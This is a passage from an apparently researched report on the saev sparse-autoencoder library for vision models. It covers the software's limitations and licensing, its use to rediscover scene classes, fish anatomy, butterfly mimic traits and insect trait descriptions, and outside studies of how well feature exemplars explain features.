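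ViT-Prisma is the closest alternative for images. It gives access to the internal activations of more than 75 vision and video models, comes with more than 80 trained SAEs, and lets users either save activations or compute them as needed. Its wide model coverage and its tools for tracing how parts of a model work together make it the better choice for comparing many models or studying more than SAE features. saev covers fewer models, but its shared batches and documented file format suit a group that trains many SAEs on its own images. saev is plausibly faster in large sweeps, but none of these sources compares the packages' speed on the same hardware.

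### Limits of the software

The rebuilt saev still assumes NVIDIA GPUs, and Stevens formally supports installation only with uv, a Python package manager, although other tools will probably work. Both versions of the protocol store every number in 32 bits. Using 16 bits would reduce the ImageNet example from 723 GB to about 360 GB but make the numbers less precise.

OSU NLP Group's September 2025 documentation still warned of the activation scaling bug that Stevens had reported in December 2024. The new shuffled loader has a setting for scaling activations to a standard length, but switching it on stops the loader with the message "scale_norm not implemented". This is safer than training on wrongly scaled data, but users who want scaling have to write that code themselves.

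According to the September documentation, users of the L0 notebook also had to replace Stevens's account name in the code and run the notebook on the machine that held the shards. Some of the later instructions also contain errors. In OSU NLP Group's *Inference*, the example for running a released SAE on one photograph fails if copied as written, because the names of two objects change between where they are created and where they are used. An experienced programmer would fix this quickly, but the intended users include biologists, who may find it harder.

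### Name, home and licence

The project was originally called SAE-V, and Stevens and colleagues first published its website under that name. The code later moved from the OSU NLP Group's GitHub account to that of its funder, the Imageomics Institute. The latest revision of the paper by Beattie and colleagues, which cites work from September 2026, gives the new address, but the installation instructions still give the old one.

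The package on PyPI is version 0.1.0. It probably predates the rebuild, because its description links to documentation at the SAE-V address. The current code is in the GitHub repository. Ecosyste.ms listed no formal GitHub releases when it last checked, but there may have been a release since, because a copy of the repository's newer GitHub page shows a DOI, a permanent identifier that archives often assign to software releases.

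That page and the project's website both list the licence as MIT, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays with the code. The citation file from April 2025 instead lists CC BY 4.0, a licence meant mainly for texts and images, but the code is very likely under MIT.

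## Use in biology and by other vision researchers, 2025 to 2026

Biologists often want to find what distinguishes two groups of animals without knowing where to look. A steering demo doesn't help much with this, because someone must first choose a feature to change. Jacob Beattie and colleagues used the rebuilt saev to test whether an SAE can suggest candidate features. They released the study in November 2025 and have since revised it. Beattie is now the first author, and his coauthors are Stevens, Su, Berger-Wolf and Neil Rosser of the University of Miami.

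### From steering known concepts to finding unknown ones

The revised February preprint, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), treats each feature as a hypothesis that a researcher tests by editing the feature. Its main examples, sand and blue feathers, are concepts that anyone could have named in advance. A researcher with labelled photographs of such a concept can train a linear probe to detect it, which is simpler than using an SAE.

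Beattie and colleagues argue that linear probes and similar methods can't be used for open-ended discovery, because no one can label examples of a concept that has no name yet, while an SAE learns its features without labels. They cite a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

Interventions can still show whether a model uses a concept or only contains it, which probes can't. But a biologist may not need to know this. If an SAE draws attention to a mark on a butterfly's wing, the biologist can check the mark on specimens whether or not the vision model relies on it.

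Discoveries are hard to score because there are no known answers to compare them with. Beattie and colleagues therefore tested rediscovery by training SAEs without labels and checking whether the features matched concepts that people had already labelled.

### TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders

The study compares the ReLU SAE from the first version of saev with two newer designs. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 1, strengths of (1.5, 0.5, 0.2) become (1.5, 0, 0). Choosing *k* fixes L0, so training doesn't need an L1 penalty, which would push the remaining strengths towards zero.

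A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, addresses a problem called feature splitting. A wide SAE may replace a general feature, such as one for birds, with many narrow ones. To discourage this, each training step picks ten random cutoffs $m$ and reconstructs the activation ten times, each time using only the first $m$ features. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{0:m} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(f(\mathbf{x}))$$

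Features near the start of the list take part in almost every reconstruction, so they have to capture patterns that are useful on their own. Later features can add detail. After training, the SAE works like any other. The two designs can also be combined, with the TopK rule replacing the penalty term.

### Rediscovering objects in ADE20K

For the first test, Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on ImageNet-1K activations from DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2. They then looked for the feature that best matched each of 151 classes in ADE20K, the dataset from the segmentation demo.

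The main measure is average precision. It ranks all patches by a feature's score, finds the fraction of patches so far that belong to the class at each patch that does, and averages these fractions. If the only two sand patches are in first and third place, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over all classes. Coverage is the share of classes whose best feature has an average precision of at least 0.3. Purity measures how many of the 16 patches on which a feature is strongest have the same label.

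They compared the SAEs with three older methods. k-means sorts activations into groups, PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and SemiNMF builds each activation from non-negative amounts of learned directions. The error column gives normalized error on ImageNet-1K.

| Method | Error | L0 | mAP | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.508 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
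| PCA | 0.288 | 256 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| SemiNMF | 0.298 | 256 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.166 | 379 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka + TopK SAE | 0.207 | 64 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.576 |

The plain SAE covers about 40 classes and PCA covers 12. Combining Matryoshka and TopK raises the number to 87.

k-means has the highest purity in this table, although the text of the study lists purity among the measures on which SAEs do better. High purity is compatible with finding very little. If a hundred clusters each contain only sky, all of them are pure, but together they cover one class at most. k-means also puts each patch in a single cluster, so a common class such as "wall" may be divided among many clusters, none of which finds more than a small part of it.

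Some of the SAE's advantage over PCA may come from having more chances to match. Each class is matched with its best feature, and the SAE has 16,384 candidates while PCA has 256. PCA could not have had as many, because DINOv3's activations have 1,024 dimensions, which limits PCA to 1,024 components.

Reconstruction error did not reliably predict which method would find concepts. A Matryoshka SAE without TopK had an error of 0.591, worse than k-means, but its mAP was 0.319. The ReLU SAE with the lowest error in the table had an mAP of 0.224. Activations from larger models and later layers were harder to reconstruct, yet the SAEs trained on them matched more classes. A user who picks an SAE from saev's plot of L0 against reconstruction error could therefore discard the one with the most recognisable features.

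The choice of vision model mattered even more. With the same SAE design, Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text, reached only 0.092 coverage. Beattie and colleagues suggest that training on images alone may produce activations that are easier to break into sparse features. The February preprint had attributed CLIP's abstract concepts, which DINOv2 lacked, to training on text. Both could be true, since ADE20K's classes are mostly visible objects and surfaces rather than abstractions such as countries.

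### Fish anatomy

The second test used FishVista, a collection of fish photographs. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 56,300 images and tested them on 4,600 others in which people had outlined ten body parts, such as the head, eye and dorsal fin. The mAP was 0.543, and seven of the ten parts had a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3.

Features matched common parts better than rare ones. Part of this trend comes from the measure, because a random ranking has an average precision about equal to the class's share of the patches. That is about 0.2 for a part that covers 20% of patches and 0.01 for one that covers 1%. But if the SAEs also learn rare parts less well, that is a serious problem for discovery, since an undescribed trait may well be small or uncommon. Beattie and colleagues suggest more data, targeted sampling or new training methods.

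Both tests used labels to choose which feature to examine for each class. The results therefore show that matching features exist, but a biologist without labels would still have to search 16,384 features to find them.

### Telling mimic butterflies apart

*Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are two butterfly species whose local subspecies have evolved to look almost identical. Biologists already know small differences that distinguish them. In the butterfly test, Beattie and colleagues trained Matryoshka TopK SAEs on 24,800 *Heliconius* images and used only subspecies labels to rank the features.

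They called the ranking score selectivity. For each image, they took a feature's highest strength on any patch. They then compared every image of one subspecies with every image of the other. If $U$ is the number of pairs in which the first subspecies has the higher value, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images, the score is

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

Suppose three *erato* images have values of 5, 4 and 2, and three *melpomene* images have 3, 1 and 0. The *erato* value is higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except 2 against 3, so the selectivity is 2 × |8/9 − 0.5| = 0.78. A score of 1 means the feature separates the subspecies perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Because of the absolute value, a feature can score highly by being stronger in either subspecies.

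The score is only useful with enough images. With three images in each group, 2 of the 20 possible orderings separate the groups perfectly, so about a tenth of unrelated features, or roughly 1,600 out of 16,384, would score 1 by chance.

A co-author with expertise in *Heliconius* wing patterns examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three pairs:

| *H. erato* | *H. melpomene* | Matches in top five | Known trait |
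|---|---|---|---|
| *cyrbia* | *cythera* | 3 | fringe of the hindwing |
| *lativitta* | *malleti* | 5 | black bar or stripes on the hindwing |
| *notabilis* | *plesseni* | 4 | position of the red forewing patch |

The top-ranked feature matched a known trait in every pair, and 12 of the 15 features matched one overall. This is a good result for a ranking that used no descriptions of wings. But the 12 matches cover only three traits, one per pair. The top five features for each pair came from several SAEs, which had often learned the same trait. The 60 to 100% success rate therefore measures how many of the suggested features matched a known trait, and gives little evidence of how many of the known differences the method would find.

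The ranking also led the researchers to a labelling error. The image labelled *melpomene* on which one feature was strongest actually showed an *erato*.

The judgments depend on one expert, who was also an author. A stricter test would have mixed in low-ranked features and hidden the ranks from the expert. The expert seems to have scored cautiously, though. Two features for the first pair might correspond to the shape of a red patch, a known trait, but the expert did not count them because their heatmaps were too diffuse.

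The one feature counted as a miss in the third pair responds to a white patch on the upper forewing of *notabilis*, where no diagnostic trait is well documented. The patch could be a real difference that nobody has described, or an accident of these photographs. Measuring it on other specimens would help to decide. Beattie and colleagues do not claim it as a discovery and leave the search for new biological findings to future work.

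### Describing insect traits

In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to write descriptions of insect body parts. They trained an SAE on DINOv2 activations from BIOSCAN-5M, a collection of insect images, about 9% of which have species labels.

Their software first finds features that make up a larger share of the active features in a species than in its genus. It draws boxes around the patches where these features are strong, then asks Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images and text, to describe the marked part. This produced a dataset of 80,000 trait descriptions for 19,000 images.

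Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.15 when the language model saw three images of a species without boxes, and 3.91 when the images had boxes from the SAE. The boxes helped, but this comparison does not show whether boxes from another method would have helped as much. Pahuja and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM, a saliency method, and found its heatmaps too diffuse, but they present this as an example and give no ratings.

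They then trained BioCLIP, a model for identifying species, on the descriptions. Its accuracy on a separate insect benchmark rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. Training with only the species names raised it to 39.6%, so most of the gain came from training on more insects, and the trait descriptions added 0.3 percentage points.

OSU-NLP-Group's *SAE Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* project ran saev. The paper's repository contains a copy of the saev code and credits saev for the training software. Its training command turns off activation rescaling, as Stevens had advised in 2024.

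### Who else uses saev

The Imageomics Institute has a fork called saev-fish-dev, described as "SAEs for dichotomous keys with fish". A dichotomous key identifies a species through a series of either-or questions about its appearance. The fork's page shows no results. Like the butterfly and insect projects, the fork comes from the groups that created or funded saev.

Researchers elsewhere have cited the February preprint, though a citation does not show that they ran its code. Chiaburu and colleagues, who work at German institutions, cite it as an early example of SAEs on vision transformers and of training on patches, but they used another library, overcomplete, for their own experiments. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the practice of showing the images that activate a feature most strongly. Three of its authors (Beattie, Chao and Berger-Wolf)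 had also worked on saev or its studies, so this citation is only partly independent.

Two other vision studies, both published at NeurIPS 2025, trained their own SAEs, and each has a separate code repository. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* is by Kim, Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University in South Korea, and *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* was led from Munich. The main experiments in these two studies, and those of Chiaburu and colleagues, do not include saev's released SAEs as a baseline.

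GitHub activity shows modest but growing interest. Ecosyste.ms recorded 39 stars and six forks in late 2025, and a copy of the repository's GitHub page from July 2026 shows 64 stars. Stars are bookmarks and do not show that anyone ran the code. Ecosyste.ms also counted ten issues (bug reports or questions) from eight accounts, including Stevens's own. Some of the people who opened them had probably tried the software.

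None of these papers and repositories shows an outside group using saev or its released SAEs for research, though such use may exist, particularly in work that does not name its training code. The available evidence suggests that saev is used mainly at Ohio State and the Imageomics Institute, while the preprint has reached a wider audience.

### How well exemplars explain features

Outside researchers have contributed more by testing vision SAEs in general. Their results matter for saev because its displays rely on exemplars.

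The most favourable results come from human ratings. Kim and colleagues mixed SAE features with raw neurons and rated how interpretable each was without knowing its type. They also asked 16 people from outside the field to rate them. Both groups found the features more interpretable than the neurons in every layer, although features in the middle layers were harder to understand than those in early or late layers. Showing the most activated patch along with the whole image made interpretation easier, which supports saev's use of heatmaps.

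The Munich-led group measured how similar a feature's strongly activating images are to one another. People judging which of two sets of images was more consistent agreed with this score in 82.8% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was only 56.6% when the two scores were close. The score measures whether the images look alike, but it can't identify which shared property the feature responds to.

The prediction test that Chiaburu and colleagues published in September 2026 addresses this more directly, because a guess that names the wrong property should predict a feature's strength poorly on other images. They ran it on 27 configurations (three vision models, three datasets and three SAE designs), with up to 200 features in each. The language model guessed each feature's property from five strongly activating images, then predicted the feature's strength on ten more, half of them random.

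The average correlation between predicted and actual feature strengths ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. Shuffling the captions in one configuration reduced the correlation from 0.35 to about zero, so the explanations contained real information. But even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in a feature's strength.

A small study with 16 valid participants compared the method with human judgment on two features, branches and water. Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is weak support for using the automated score in place of human judgment. Captions also lose visual detail, so a low score may reflect a poor caption rather than a confusing feature.

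These SAEs were also much less sparse than saev's. The TopK versions kept 20% of 12,288 features active, about 2,460 per patch, while the best SAE in the ADE20K test kept 64. This may explain why TopK came last here, with average correlations no higher than 0.16, after doing so well for Beattie and colleagues. The ReLU versions had about half of their features active. Only the third design, which picks at most 100 features one at a time, was comparably sparse, and it had the highest score. The low scores therefore don't measure how saev's features would perform, but they are a reason to test those features in the same way.

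Gu and colleagues tested which kinds of evidence improve explanations. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar-looking images activated the feature more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. For bird features from DINOv3, the model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only strongly activating images with heatmaps, and 73.0% when it also saw images with low activation. Adding low-activation images would be an easy improvement to saev's displays, since the software already computes every feature's strength on every patch.

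They also changed a feature inside the model and used a separate decoder to turn the edited activations back into a picture. One feature seemed to represent pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening it turned the tail white, which suggested the feature was about colour. Adding such pictures to the other evidence raised accuracy on the bird features from 73.0% to 74.8%, and helped in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and vision model.

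When Gu and colleagues ran the new pictures through the vision model and SAE again, the edited feature had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. They attribute the failures to limits of both the SAEs and the picture decoder. A picture of an edited feature can therefore be misleading too, so a biologist would still need to check the trait on real specimens.
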